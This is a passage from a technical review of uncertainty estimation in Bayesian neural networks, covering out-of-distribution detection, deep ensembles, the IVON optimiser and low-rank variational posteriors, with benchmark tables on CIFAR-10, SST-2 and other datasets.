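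Mutual information performed poorly on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.687. Raina and Schmah blame the single Gaussian prior they used there, since they had used a mixture prior on MNIST. But in Raina's other study, mutual information reached 0.961 on MNIST with a single Gaussian prior. It also reached 0.930 on CIFAR-10 with a prior taken from pretrained weights, after Raina widened the last layer's distributions. Too little variation in the last layer's posterior is therefore another plausible cause.

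The largest averaged logit, the best score on CIFAR-10, still rejected 28% of familiar images when it detected 95% of unfamiliar ones. If 100 of every 10,000 images were unfamiliar, it would detect 95 of them but also reject about 2,800 familiar images. The false-positive rate was 51% when the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, whose objects are similar to those in CIFAR-10.

The best score also depends on the outside dataset. With 500 training digits, the deterministic network's distance to neighbours had an AUROC of 0.904 on NotMNIST, higher than any Bayesian score. The Bayesian network still did better on average. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) warns that AUROC depends on both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test.

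### Why a posterior can be certain far from its data

D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, argue that Bayesian inference alone gives no reason to expect uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model allows only two functions, f(x) = x and f(x) = x + 1, with noise of variance 1, and the data come from f(x) = x. After 20 observations, the posterior typically favours the correct function by about 22,000 to 1. Even if every observation had x between 0 and 2, the model's predictions are as certain at x = 1,000 as at x = 1, because only one plausible function remains.

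Uncertainty away from the data therefore depends on the prior over functions, which describes how plausible each function is before any data arrive. In a neural network, the architecture and the prior on the weights determine this prior. The table compares two priors over functions after a single observation at x = 1 with noise of variance 0.01. Under the smooth prior, the function's values at two inputs have covariance exp(−distance²/2), known as the RBF kernel, so they are similar when the inputs are close and almost unrelated when the inputs are far apart. The linear prior allows only lines y = wx, with w drawn from N(0, 1).

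| Test input | Variance, smooth prior | Variance, linear prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the training input) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0 | 0.636 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.982 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.089 |

Under the smooth prior, the variance is low only near the observation, so it could serve as an out-of-distribution score. Under the linear prior, the variance is zero at x = 0, where there is no data, and the same at −1 as at the training input. Both posteriors are exact, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

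D'Angelo and Henning calculated exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks, treating classification as regression. With ReLU units, the uncertainty did not follow the training data even in two dimensions. For example, it stayed low in the empty space between two rings of points. In a similar two-dimensional problem, HMC on finite-width networks gave much the same pattern of uncertainty as the exact calculation for infinite ones, so the mean-field approximation is not the only obstacle. HMC's moderate scores for detecting SVHN and CIFAR-100 images are consistent with this. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the smooth prior, which suggests a different architecture can help.

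That remedy may not carry over to images. D'Angelo and Henning trained models to separate pairs of MNIST digits, using 1,000 images for each pair. The smooth prior gave the best accuracy but was no better than the others at detecting outside images. This prior measures distance pixel by pixel, and by that measure some pictures of clothing were closer to the training digits than some test digits were.

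They also see a conflict between good prediction and OOD detection. On data from a repeating curve, a model whose prior allowed only periodic functions had a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 with the smooth prior. But the periodic prior also led to confident predictions far beyond the training range. Those predictions are useful if the pattern continues there, but low uncertainty no longer indicates a familiar input.

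### A limit on confidence at great distances

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They proved that with a Gaussian distribution over the weights, even just those of the last layer, a two-class ReLU network's confidence stays below one however large the input grows. This removes the problem that Hein and colleagues found.

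Let φ be the values that enter the last layer, and let that layer's weights have mean μ and covariance Σ. The averaged prediction then has approximately the confidence 1/(1 + exp(−|z|)), where

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

The numerator is the average logit, and φᵀΣφ is the logit's variance. Once the input is far enough away, φ grows in proportion to the input's distance. The logit's average and standard deviation then grow at the same rate, so z approaches a constant. The table shows this for a single weight with mean 1, where φ is a number.

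| Standard deviation of the weight | Confidence at φ = 1 | Confidence at φ = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deterministic) | 0.731 | 0.99995 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | 0.99979 | 0.9999999 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.829 | 0.831 |

The limit is below one in both Bayesian cases, but it is only useful when the weight has a wide distribution. For a last layer with many weights, the proved bound on |z| is ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest variance in any direction. In a mean-field posterior, this is the smallest variance of any single weight, so one weight with very small variance makes the bound nearly useless. The actual confidence can be lower than the bound implies.

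Kristiadi and colleagues tested the idea with Laplace approximations. They chose the Gaussian's width partly by how uncertain it made the network on noise images. For a CIFAR-10 network and noise scaled up 2,000 times, a last-layer Gaussian raised AUROC from 0.109 to 1.000. On SVHN images, AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The last-layer method failed on similar noise for MNIST, with an AUROC of 0.096, while a Gaussian over all layers that included correlations between weights reached 0.973. The theorem covers only two-class classification, and these networks had ten classes.

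In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), the same researchers acknowledge that such networks can still be overconfident far from the training data, because the logit's variance grows only with the square of the distance. They add a component whose variance grows with the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average logit, so z falls towards zero and a two-class network's confidence falls towards 0.5.

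The two arguments are compatible, and the linear model y = wx illustrates both. If its output is the logit of a two-class network, confidence stays below one no matter how large x gets, as Kristiadi and colleagues proved. But its variance is the same at x = −1 as at the training input, which is the failure D'Angelo and Henning describe. The theorem assumes ReLU units, a Gaussian with some variance in every direction and inputs that grow without limit. It does not imply that uncertainty is higher wherever training data are missing. Images of letters have the same range of pixel values as images of digits, so the theorem gives little reason to expect low confidence on letters.

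### Detectors without a weight posterior

Bayesian detectors have to compete with scores that need only one pass through an ordinary network. These include the largest softmax probability, the largest logit and the energy score, which uses log Σ_k exp(z_k). In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues describe the largest softmax probability as still highly competitive. In Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment, the deterministic network's largest logit came close to the best Bayesian score. Their deterministic methods took 0.002 to 0.03 seconds, and the Bayesian ones took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds.

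*VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) tested a deterministic classifier that learns a typical set of features for each class. On CIFAR-10, the classifier had an accuracy of 86.4%, an expected calibration error of 0.010 and an AUROC of 0.802 for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. It matched or beat most of ten other methods, including Monte Carlo dropout, but Bayes by Backprop was not among them. The AUROC is not directly comparable with Raina and Schmah's because the two studies used different out-of-distribution datasets.

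Detectors that use a network's internal features can do very well on inputs that are very different from the training data, as the Mahalanobis detector did on SVHN in the comparison with HMC. But when Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on only aeroplanes, cats and trucks, a Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537 for dogs, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the network to learn features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped.

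Li and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods do not solve this problem, because a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign. If every weight sample confidently labels a dog as a cat, both predictive entropy and mutual information are low. For ImageNet networks, keeping only the features that best separated a particular outside dataset raised the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. Choosing those features requires examples of the unfamiliar images in advance, and in one network, features chosen for one outside dataset made detection worse on others.

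## Deep ensembles and ensembles of Bayesian networks

Averaging over weights lowers confidence only where the sampled networks disagree. Networks trained separately from different random starts usually disagree more than networks whose weights are sampled from one Gaussian. This is the most common explanation for why deep ensembles work well.

### Disagreement between separate solutions

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared the two sources of disagreement by training networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, then drawing further networks from the region around each trained one. They drew these using random directions, dropout, and Gaussians with and without correlations between weights. Separately trained networks had almost perpendicular weight vectors and made widely different predictions. Networks drawn around one solution made similar predictions,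 even when their weights were far apart.

Adding noise to a network's weights produces networks that disagree, but averaging them helps only if they stay accurate. If a network classifies 90% of images correctly in a ten-class problem, a second network with the same accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree with it on 18.9% of images. Changing the first network's labels at random until 18.9% of them differed would cut accuracy to 73.2%. Fort and colleagues used these two cases as limits. They found that separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and disagreement than any networks drawn from around one solution. The difference was larger for harder datasets and more powerful networks.

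Averaging networks reduces the error variance more when their errors are less correlated. If each network's error has a variance of 0.09, averaging five networks reduces the variance to 0.083 when the errors have a correlation of 0.9, and to 0.040 when the correlation is 0.3.

Fort and colleagues found a similar contrast on SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. They measured the disagreement among five networks with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is closely related to mutual information. The divergence was 0.384 for separately trained networks, 0.087 for networks drawn from a Gaussian with correlations between weights, and 0.034 for networks drawn from a Gaussian without them. They fitted these Gaussians to weights from the end of ordinary training, so Bayes by Backprop might learn a Gaussian of a different width.

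Curved paths of low loss connect the solutions, although a straight line between two of them passes through weights with high loss. Accuracy stays nearly constant along these curved paths while the predictions change.

### Whether an ensemble is Bayesian

The one-weight model y = wx illustrates the case against calling ensembles Bayesian. Its exact posterior has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5, but the training loss has a single minimum, so every ensemble member ends at w = 0.5 and the ensemble has zero variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* objects more generally that ensembles lack the formal justification of variational inference or sampling. According to *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021), sampling from the true posterior requires adding random noise to the training updates, which ordinary ensembles don't do.

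In 2020, Pearce and colleagues proposed a partial remedy that pulls each member towards its own random draw from the prior. In the one-weight model, this gives the members a variance of 0.25. Also adding noise of variance 1 to each member's copy of the label would give the exact posterior variance of 0.5.

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, defend the Bayesian reading by arguing that the goal is to approximate the predictive integral, which does not require samples from the posterior or even a faithful approximation to it. Five networks that reach different solutions cover more of this integral than five that make nearly the same predictions, which add little to the estimate from a single network. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) similarly describes an ensemble as a very rough Monte Carlo estimate, and *Deep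 Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) sets out assumptions under which it is an approximate Bayesian method.

*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (2025) shows that ensembles are equivalent to Bayesian networks with a very flexible prior learned from the data. This prior maximises p(D), the probability of the training labels, by including only the weights that fit them best. If several sets of weights fit equally well, the prior can spread over all of them. The posterior is then the same as the prior, and the Bayesian prediction is an average over those sets. A strict Bayesian can object that this prior depends on the training labels and so does not describe what was plausible before the data arrived.

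The dispute is therefore largely about definitions. Researchers can separately test whether an ensemble's predictions resemble the posterior's by comparing them with predictions from HMC.

### Combining Bayes by Backprop networks

An ensemble can also consist of Bayesian networks, each with its own distribution over weights, so that it covers several solutions and the region around each. Seligmann and colleagues compared an ensemble of Bayes by Backprop (BBB) networks with an ensemble of deterministic networks on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give the total variation distance from HMC's predicted probabilities, which is zero when the predictions match.

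| Corruption level | Accuracy, BBB ensemble | Accuracy, deterministic ensemble | ECE, BBB ensemble | ECE, deterministic ensemble | Distance from HMC, BBB ensemble | Distance from HMC, deterministic ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.929 | 0.944 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 0.122 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.878 | 0.903 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.170 | 0.196 |
| 3 | 0.786 | 0.838 | 0.033 | 0.027 | 0.204 | 0.253 |
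| 5 | 0.621 | 0.733 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.247 | 0.310 |

Combining the networks helped a lot. A single Bayes by Backprop network had an accuracy of 0.898 on clean images and an ECE of 0.268 at level 5. At that level, the ensemble's average confidence was about 12 percentage points lower than the single network's, and its accuracy was about 4 points higher.

The deterministic ensemble was still more accurate and better calibrated at every level, mainly because its members were more accurate to begin with. The Bayes by Backprop ensemble was closer to HMC throughout, but on these images a better approximation to the posterior did not lead to better predictions. This is consistent with HMC's own poor accuracy under corruption.

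Regression gave a similar result. On PovertyMap, the average gap between the stated and observed coverage of prediction intervals was 0.333 for one Bayes by Backprop network, 0.309 for an ensemble of them and 0.283 for a deterministic ensemble. On the gap splits of the Energy dataset, combining Bayes by Backprop networks raised the log-likelihood from −64.3 to −22.2, but the deterministic ensemble scored −4.4, though the error bars on these scores are wide. Combining several mean-field networks recovered only some of the uncertainty missing between clusters of data.

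Averaging more networks can make calibration worse. Seligmann and colleagues found that one SWAG network had an ECE of 0.018 at level 5, while an ensemble of SWAG networks had an ECE of 0.082 because it was underconfident. This happens because an ensemble's confidence can't exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher than theirs. If every member is calibrated, with an accuracy and average confidence of 80%, the ensemble's confidence is at most 80%, while its accuracy might be 84%.

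Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, therefore recommend tuning the ensemble as a whole. For example, a user can choose one temperature that gives the averaged prediction the best NLL on held-out data, instead of calibrating each member separately. In tests on images, graphs, tables and text, joint tuning generally matched or beat separate tuning. The benefits were clearest for temperature scaling and for deciding when to stop training.

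### Why Bayesian members help less in large ensembles

In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a distribution around each solution still helps as an ensemble grows. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SST-2 (film-review sentences) and QM9 (molecules). For each combination of dataset and network, they trained 30 deterministic networks and built ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members.

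They then added a distribution around each trained network, using SWAG, a last-layer Laplace approximation or a more flexible version of that approximation. They also trained networks with Monte Carlo dropout and IVON. They did not include Bayes by Backprop, so the closest substitute is IVON, which also assumes independent weights. The table gives the NLL on CIFAR-100 (lower is better).

| Members | Deterministic | SWAG | IVON |
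|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.960 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.802 | 0.814 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.772 | 0.785 |

The Bayesian methods were better than deterministic ensembles with one or two members and worse with five or more, except on CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two networks, where deterministic ensembles became better only at ten members. With 20 members on CIFAR-100, the ECE was 0.049 for the deterministic ensemble, 0.079 for SWAG and 0.067 for IVON. Ensembles with dropout remained slightly better than deterministic ones on the film reviews and molecules, possibly because dropout also regularised the networks better. IVON failed to train on the molecules.

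Jordahn and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. Drawing more than 200 weight samples made no difference, and weighting the members almost equally worked best. But narrowing the distributions nearly always improved the predictions. The distributions were too wide for an ensemble, probably because each Bayesian network had been tuned on its own. For SWAG on CIFAR-10, an intermediate width beat the deterministic ensemble, most clearly with five or ten members. Some local uncertainty can therefore help if the user tunes it for the whole ensemble.

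The Bayesian ensembles were better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Their AUROC was higher even with 10 or 20 members, but only slightly, and their predictions on familiar data were worse. The best method also varied between datasets. On the molecules, an ensemble that used only the mean weights from SWAG detected unfamiliar inputs better than one that sampled from the full distribution.

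### A test on interatomic potentials

Chemists use neural networks to predict the energy of a group of atoms, because calculating it from quantum mechanics is slow. Uncertainty estimates can show when a prediction is unsafe or which structure to calculate next. In *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, using networks with only about 2,700 weights.

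They trained an ensemble of ten deterministic networks and two versions of Bayes by Backprop, one with local reparameterisation and one with Flipout. They repeated the training on a fifth of the data. Errors are in electronvolts per atom. Times are for one processor core, and the ensemble's time includes all ten members.

| Data and method | Mean absolute error | NLL | Calibration error | Training time (minutes) |
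|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data, ensemble | 0.005 | −4.65 | 0.05 | 350 |
| All data, local reparameterisation | 0.014 | −3.44 | 0.08 | 3,030 |
| All data, Flipout | 0.017 | −3.24 | 0.19 | 1,133 |
| One fifth, ensemble | 0.023 | −3.67 | 0.10 | 40 |
| One fifth, local reparameterisation | 0.033 | −2.79 | 0.17 | 93 |
| One fifth, Flipout | 0.031 | −2.83 | 0.17 | 320 |

The ensemble did better on every measure in the table, and all ten members together trained in less time than one Bayesian network. Its uncertainty also tracked its errors better, explaining 51% of the variation in error size on the full dataset, compared with 23% to 25% for Bayes by Backprop. With less data, the Bayesian networks had a slightly lower root mean squared error (0.075 against 0.082), which suggests fewer large mistakes, but this difference is within the variation between training runs.

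Farris and colleagues chose the Bayesian networks' settings by squared error, because tuning them on the ELBO gave unstable uncertainty estimates. Different tuning might have improved the networks' calibration. The test structures also came from the same collection as the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about unfamiliar materials.

### Ensembles with shared weights

BatchEnsemble is an attempt to get the benefits of an ensemble at close to the cost of one network. All members share a weight matrix W, and member i rescales its rows and columns with two short vectors, r_i and s_i:

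W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries. For four members, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 1,008,000 numbers, instead of four million for separate networks.

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found that this saving removed most of the benefit. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on clean images, the strongest corruptions and SVHN. Disagreement in the table is the Jensen–Shannon divergence on corrupted images.

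| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | Disagreement, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.941 | 0.034 | 0.323 | – | 0.893 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.936 | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.088 | 0.884 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.938 | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.008 | 0.888 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.952 | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.176 | 0.924 |

BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network, and its members' predictions hardly differed. In a smaller test on MNIST, the four members had nearly identical weights and predictions. Zamyatin and colleagues also prove that BatchEnsemble can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight combinations available to separate networks. Even that small fraction could contain very different functions, so the measured predictions are stronger evidence that the members are alike. The original BatchEnsemble paper reported better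 results with wider networks and much longer training, a setting Zamyatin and colleagues did not test.

### Comparisons at equal cost

Deterministic ensembles take much less time to train than ensembles of Bayesian networks. The table combines the CIFAR-10 results of Seligmann and colleagues with their estimated training times, assuming five members per ensemble.

| Method | Relative training time | Stored numbers per weight | Accuracy, clean | ECE, level 5 |
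|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 1 | 1 | 0.925 | 0.217 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 5 | 2 | 0.898 | 0.268 |
| Deterministic ensemble | 5 | 5 | 0.944 | 0.075 |
| Bayes by Backprop ensemble | 25 | 10 | 0.929 | 0.114 |

The deterministic ensemble can be trained in the time it takes to train one Bayes by Backprop network, and it was better on both measures. The Bayes by Backprop ensemble took five times as long to train as the deterministic ensemble and still did worse. IVON, a faster variational method, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If IVON takes three times as long as ordinary training, two IVON networks take as long to train as six deterministic ones. On CIFAR-100, five deterministic networks had a lower NLL (0.799) than two IVON networks (0.865).

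The ranking on CIFAR-10 is the same when the methods use equal computation per prediction. The Bayes by Backprop network averaged 50 weight samples per prediction, ten times as many passes as a five-member ensemble needs, and was still less accurate. One exception is the referral of retinal images from India, where a mean-field network with five samples did much better than a three-member ensemble. This advantage did not carry over to more severe disease. Ensembles also help little when their members are fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model.

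A single variational network is still a sensible choice when storage is tight, because it stores two numbers per weight, while an ensemble of five ordinary networks stores five. It also suits programs that explore by drawing new weights for each decision, since an ensemble offers only as many sets of weights as it has members, although Bayes by Backprop has had mixed results on such problems. It can also suit devices that can run only one pass per prediction. An ordinary ensemble needs one pass per member, but the single-pass method of Klein and colleagues lets a Bayesian network predict in one, with a loss of accuracy on harder data.

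## Other optimisers, richer posteriors and calibration losses

A single network trained with Bayes by Backprop is hard to optimise, and treating its weights as independent distorts its uncertainty. Several researchers have tried to correct these problems without training an ensemble, by changing the optimiser, the shape of the posterior or the loss. Any of these changes can also raise accuracy simply by improving training, so a better score does not always come from a better approximation to the posterior.

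### Natural gradients and the IVON update

Bayes by Backprop moves a weight's mean in proportion to its gradient, whatever the weight's standard deviation σ. But moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 changes the distribution by a KL divergence of 50 nats if σ = 0.01, and by only 0.005 nats if σ = 1. Natural-gradient methods control the change in the distribution instead of the change in the parameters. For the mean, they multiply the gradient by σ², so more uncertain weights take larger steps for the same gradient.

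Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, applied this idea to large networks with IVON, short for Improved Variational Online Newton. For each weight, IVON stores a mean m, a running average g of the gradient, and an estimate h of the loss's curvature, which is high if the loss rises steeply when the weight changes. It does not train σ separately but calculates it from the curvature:

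σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

Here λ is usually the number of training examples, and δ is the weight decay, which takes the place of the prior. One update has six steps:

1. Draw w = m + σε, with ε from N(0, 1), and compute the minibatch's average gradient ĝ at w.
2. Estimate the curvature as ĥ = ĝ(w − m)/σ².
3. Update the average gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
4. Update the curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
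5. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm)/(h + δ), where α is the learning rate and ḡ is g corrected for having started at zero.
6. Recalculate σ.

In the one-weight model y = wx, λ and δ are both 1. With m = 0.5 and σ = 0.127, a draw of ε = 1 gives a curvature estimate of −2.94, and ε = −1 gives 4.94. The two estimates average to 1, the true curvature. Once h reaches 1, the formula for σ gives a variance of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5, the exact posterior variance.

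A negative estimate ĥ could make h + δ negative, leaving σ undefined. The last term in step 4 prevents this. With that term included, the step multiplies h + δ by 1 + x + x²/2, which is never below 0.5, where x = (1 − β₂)(ĥ − h)/(h + δ).

IVON's accuracy and calibration depend on how it estimates curvature. When Shen and colleagues replaced step 2 with the squared minibatch gradient, a shortcut similar to the one Graves used in 2011, a ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.6% to 88.8% and its ECE rose from 0.009 to 0.070.

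### Gains from training and gains from averaging

Shen and colleagues tested each IVON network with only its mean weights and again with predictions averaged over 64 weight samples, to separate the effect of training from that of model averaging. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. AdamW is a widely used optimiser for ordinary networks.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | ECE, ImageNet | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | ECE, CIFAR-100 |
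|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
| IVON, averaged | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

SGD is the fairer baseline, because AdamW overfitted the smaller datasets. On ImageNet, IVON's mean weights alone gave most of its gain in accuracy over SGD, so most of the gain came from better optimisation or regularisation. Shen and colleagues suggest that the sampled noise moves training towards regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The improvement in calibration came mostly from averaging predictions over sampled weights. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights were worse calibrated than SGD's, and averaging reduced ECE by a factor of seven.

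Averaging does not always improve calibration. For a small ResNet-20 on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, it raised ECE from 0.020 to 0.060. That network classified only 51% of images correctly and was already well calibrated, so lowering its confidence probably made it underconfident.

Shen and colleagues also trained GPT-2 language models from scratch on 49 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The largest, with 773 million weights, reached a perplexity of 12.6 on held-out text with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so IVON lowered the NLL by about 0.03 nats per token. Averaging over more than eight weight samples lowered perplexity further. Perplexity alone does not show whether the models were calibrated.

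IVON took the same time as SGD and AdamW to train ResNet-20. For the two smaller GPT-2 models, it took 19% to 23% longer than AdamW and used up to 17% more memory. Shen and colleagues drew one weight sample per update and trained GPT-2 stably with 16-bit numbers. Both choices help explain why IVON's overhead was so much smaller than that of the earlier version Seligmann and colleagues tested.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 suggests that poor optimisation causes much of the weakness of Bayes by Backprop. Shen and colleagues trained ResNet-20 with Bayes by Backprop and with IVON, using independent Gaussians that started from the same distribution. Bayes by Backprop had an accuracy of 91.1% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.053, while IVON had 92.7% and 0.008. SGD was between them, with 91.9% and 0.040. Both Bayes by Backprop and IVON make the mean-field assumption, so it cannot explain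 the difference between them, although better tuning could account for part of that difference.

### Starting values and independent tests

IVON's results depend heavily on the starting value of h. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a value of 0.5 gave the best accuracy and calibration, while 0.01 gave 86.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.102. At 0.001, the network did no better than guessing. With that setting, each weight starts with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is roughly the usual size of the weights in the network's early layers.

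With β₂ = 0.99999 and about 200,000 updates, the starting value still has a weight of roughly 14% in the final running average, so the learned standard deviations depend partly on a number the user chose.

An unsuitable starting value could explain why Seligmann and colleagues got an accuracy of only 0.842 on clean CIFAR-10 images. In tests by Shen and colleagues, starting values of 0.005 and 0.01 gave accuracies of 0.828 and 0.867. The earlier version of IVON also damped the curvature estimates and applied weight decay at a different step, but these differences probably did not matter much. An ensemble of networks trained with the earlier version won a 2021 competition to match HMC's predictions, and the newer version does about as well on the same tasks.

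Independent tests of IVON since 2025 have had mixed results. It had a lower NLL than a deterministic network in the comparison by Jordahn and colleagues, but came last, along with Bayes by Backprop, in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect*. In *VIKING*, Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10. With IVON, its accuracy was 83.5%, but its average confidence was only 76.3% and its NLL was 0.817, against 0.536 for a deterministic network. The deterministic network's accuracy was also low, at 82.4%, so the training setup probably explains why IVON's accuracy was so far below the 92.7% that Shen and colleagues reported, but it does not explain IVON's worse NLL.

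Fadel and colleagues also found that IVON learned almost the same variance for every weight, perhaps partly because every weight starts with the same value of h. Shen and colleagues provide some evidence that these variances are informative. They used the variances to estimate the test loss during ImageNet training, and the estimate followed the real loss closely, although they had chosen the starting value of h partly to make the estimate accurate.

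On unfamiliar data, IVON's advantage is smaller. Its AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 images from SVHN was 0.892, compared with 0.870 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.867 for SGD. It did best on mildly corrupted images, but SWAG clearly beat it on strongly corrupted ones. Shen and colleagues plot an example where IVON is suitably uncertain between two groups of training points, but Fadel and colleagues found its uncertainty uninformative on a similar curve.

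### Rank-1 factors and low-rank weights

A better optimiser still leaves the weights independent, so other methods add correlations between them. A full correlation table for a million weights would have a trillion entries, so practical methods let groups of weights share random factors.

In 2020, Michael Dusenberry and colleagues proposed rank-1 factors, which multiply an ordinary weight matrix W₀ by two short random vectors. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, write each weight as

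w_ij = W₀_ij (1 + r_i s_j)

A draw of r_i affects every weight in row i, and a draw of s_j affects every weight in column j, so weights that share a row or column can vary together. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs 1,004,000 numbers, while Bayes by Backprop needs two million.

Toure and Stephens save far more by replacing the whole matrix with the product of two thin ones, W = ABᵀ. Each weight is then a sum of r products, where r is the rank:

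w_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_jk

They train an independent Gaussian for each entry of A and B, using Bayes by Backprop with a mixture prior. With r = 15, the same layer needs only 60,000 numbers. Although the entries of A and B are independent, two weights in the same row share entries of A and have the covariance

Cov(w_ij, w_ij′) = Σ_k Var(A_ik) · E(B_jk) · E(B_j′k)

For example, the covariance is 1.5 when r = 1, the entry of A has a variance of 0.25, and the two entries of B have means of 2 and 3. Farquhar and colleagues found correlations of the same kind in deep linear networks. Two weights in different rows and columns share no entries, so they remain uncorrelated.

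The posterior is "singular" because every sampled matrix has a rank of at most r, which rules out almost all possible weight matrices. This does little harm if a good weight matrix is already close to low rank. Toure and Stephens prove that, for a single layer, the best rank-r version of a matrix changes the expected loss by at most

L · R · √(sum of squared discarded singular values)

L limits how fast the loss changes with the layer's output, R is the greatest length of an input, and the singular values measure how strongly the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. In a Transformer trained on film reviews, the singular values of the word-embedding layer, which holds about 70% of the parameters, decreased quickly.

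Toure and Stephens tested the methods on several tasks. The table covers two of them, judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive (SST-2) and predicting deaths among adults in intensive care from hospital records. The AUROC columns show how well mutual information separated the review sentences from news articles, and the adults' records from those of newborns.

| Method | Stored numbers, SST-2 | Accuracy, SST-2 | NLL, SST-2 | AUROC, news | NLL, hospital | AUROC, newborns |
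|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 9.9 million | 0.812 | 0.490 | 0.500 | 0.284 | 0.500 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 19.8 million | 0.752 | 0.552 | 0.622 | 0.401 | 0.770 |
| Rank-1 factors | 10.0 million | 0.795 | 0.507 | 0.613 | 0.317 | 0.705 |
| Low-rank weights | 1.5 million | 0.806 | 0.527 | 0.640 | 0.433 | 0.802 |
| Deep ensemble (5) | 49.6 million | 0.825 | 0.434 | 0.657 | 0.300 | 0.738 |

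The low-rank network was much more accurate than full Bayes by Backprop on SST-2 and slightly better at detecting unfamiliar inputs on both tasks, though the detection differences are within the variation between training runs. The deterministic network's AUROC of 0.500 doesn't reflect its quality, because a single network always has a mutual information of zero. Entropy would have been a fairer score.

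Rank-1 factors gave better NLL than low-rank weights but less useful uncertainty estimates. In forecasts of Beijing air pollution, the prediction intervals contained 45% of the true values with rank-1 factors and 79% with either low-rank weights or full Bayes by Backprop. The ensemble's intervals contained only 31%, although its average error was the lowest.

It is unclear whether the correlations caused the low-rank network's gains. On SST-2, giving every weight its own distribution cut accuracy by six percentage points, so far fewer noisy parameters could explain most of the recovery. The comparison does not include a deterministic low-rank network, which would have helped to test this. The speed advantage is also uncertain. Training on SST-2 took 8 minutes, compared with 23 for full Bayes by Backprop, but in a controlled test each pass through the data was only 9% faster.

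### The calibration gap on SST-2

The low-rank network was poorly calibrated on SST-2, with an ECE of 0.166, compared with 0.066 for an ensemble of five deterministic networks. Toure and Stephens combined five low-rank networks and averaged 20 weight samples from each. The ECE fell to 0.054, the NLL fell from 0.523 to 0.415, and the AUROC for news articles rose from 0.638 to 0.731. All three scores were better than the deterministic ensemble's, although accuracy was slightly lower (0.814 against 0.825).

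The ensemble's accuracy was only about one point higher, so the large drop in ECE must have come mostly from lower confidence, which means the single low-rank network was overconfident. This does not fit well with Toure and Stephens' suggestion that the rank limit keeps uncertainty broad and makes predictions less sharp.

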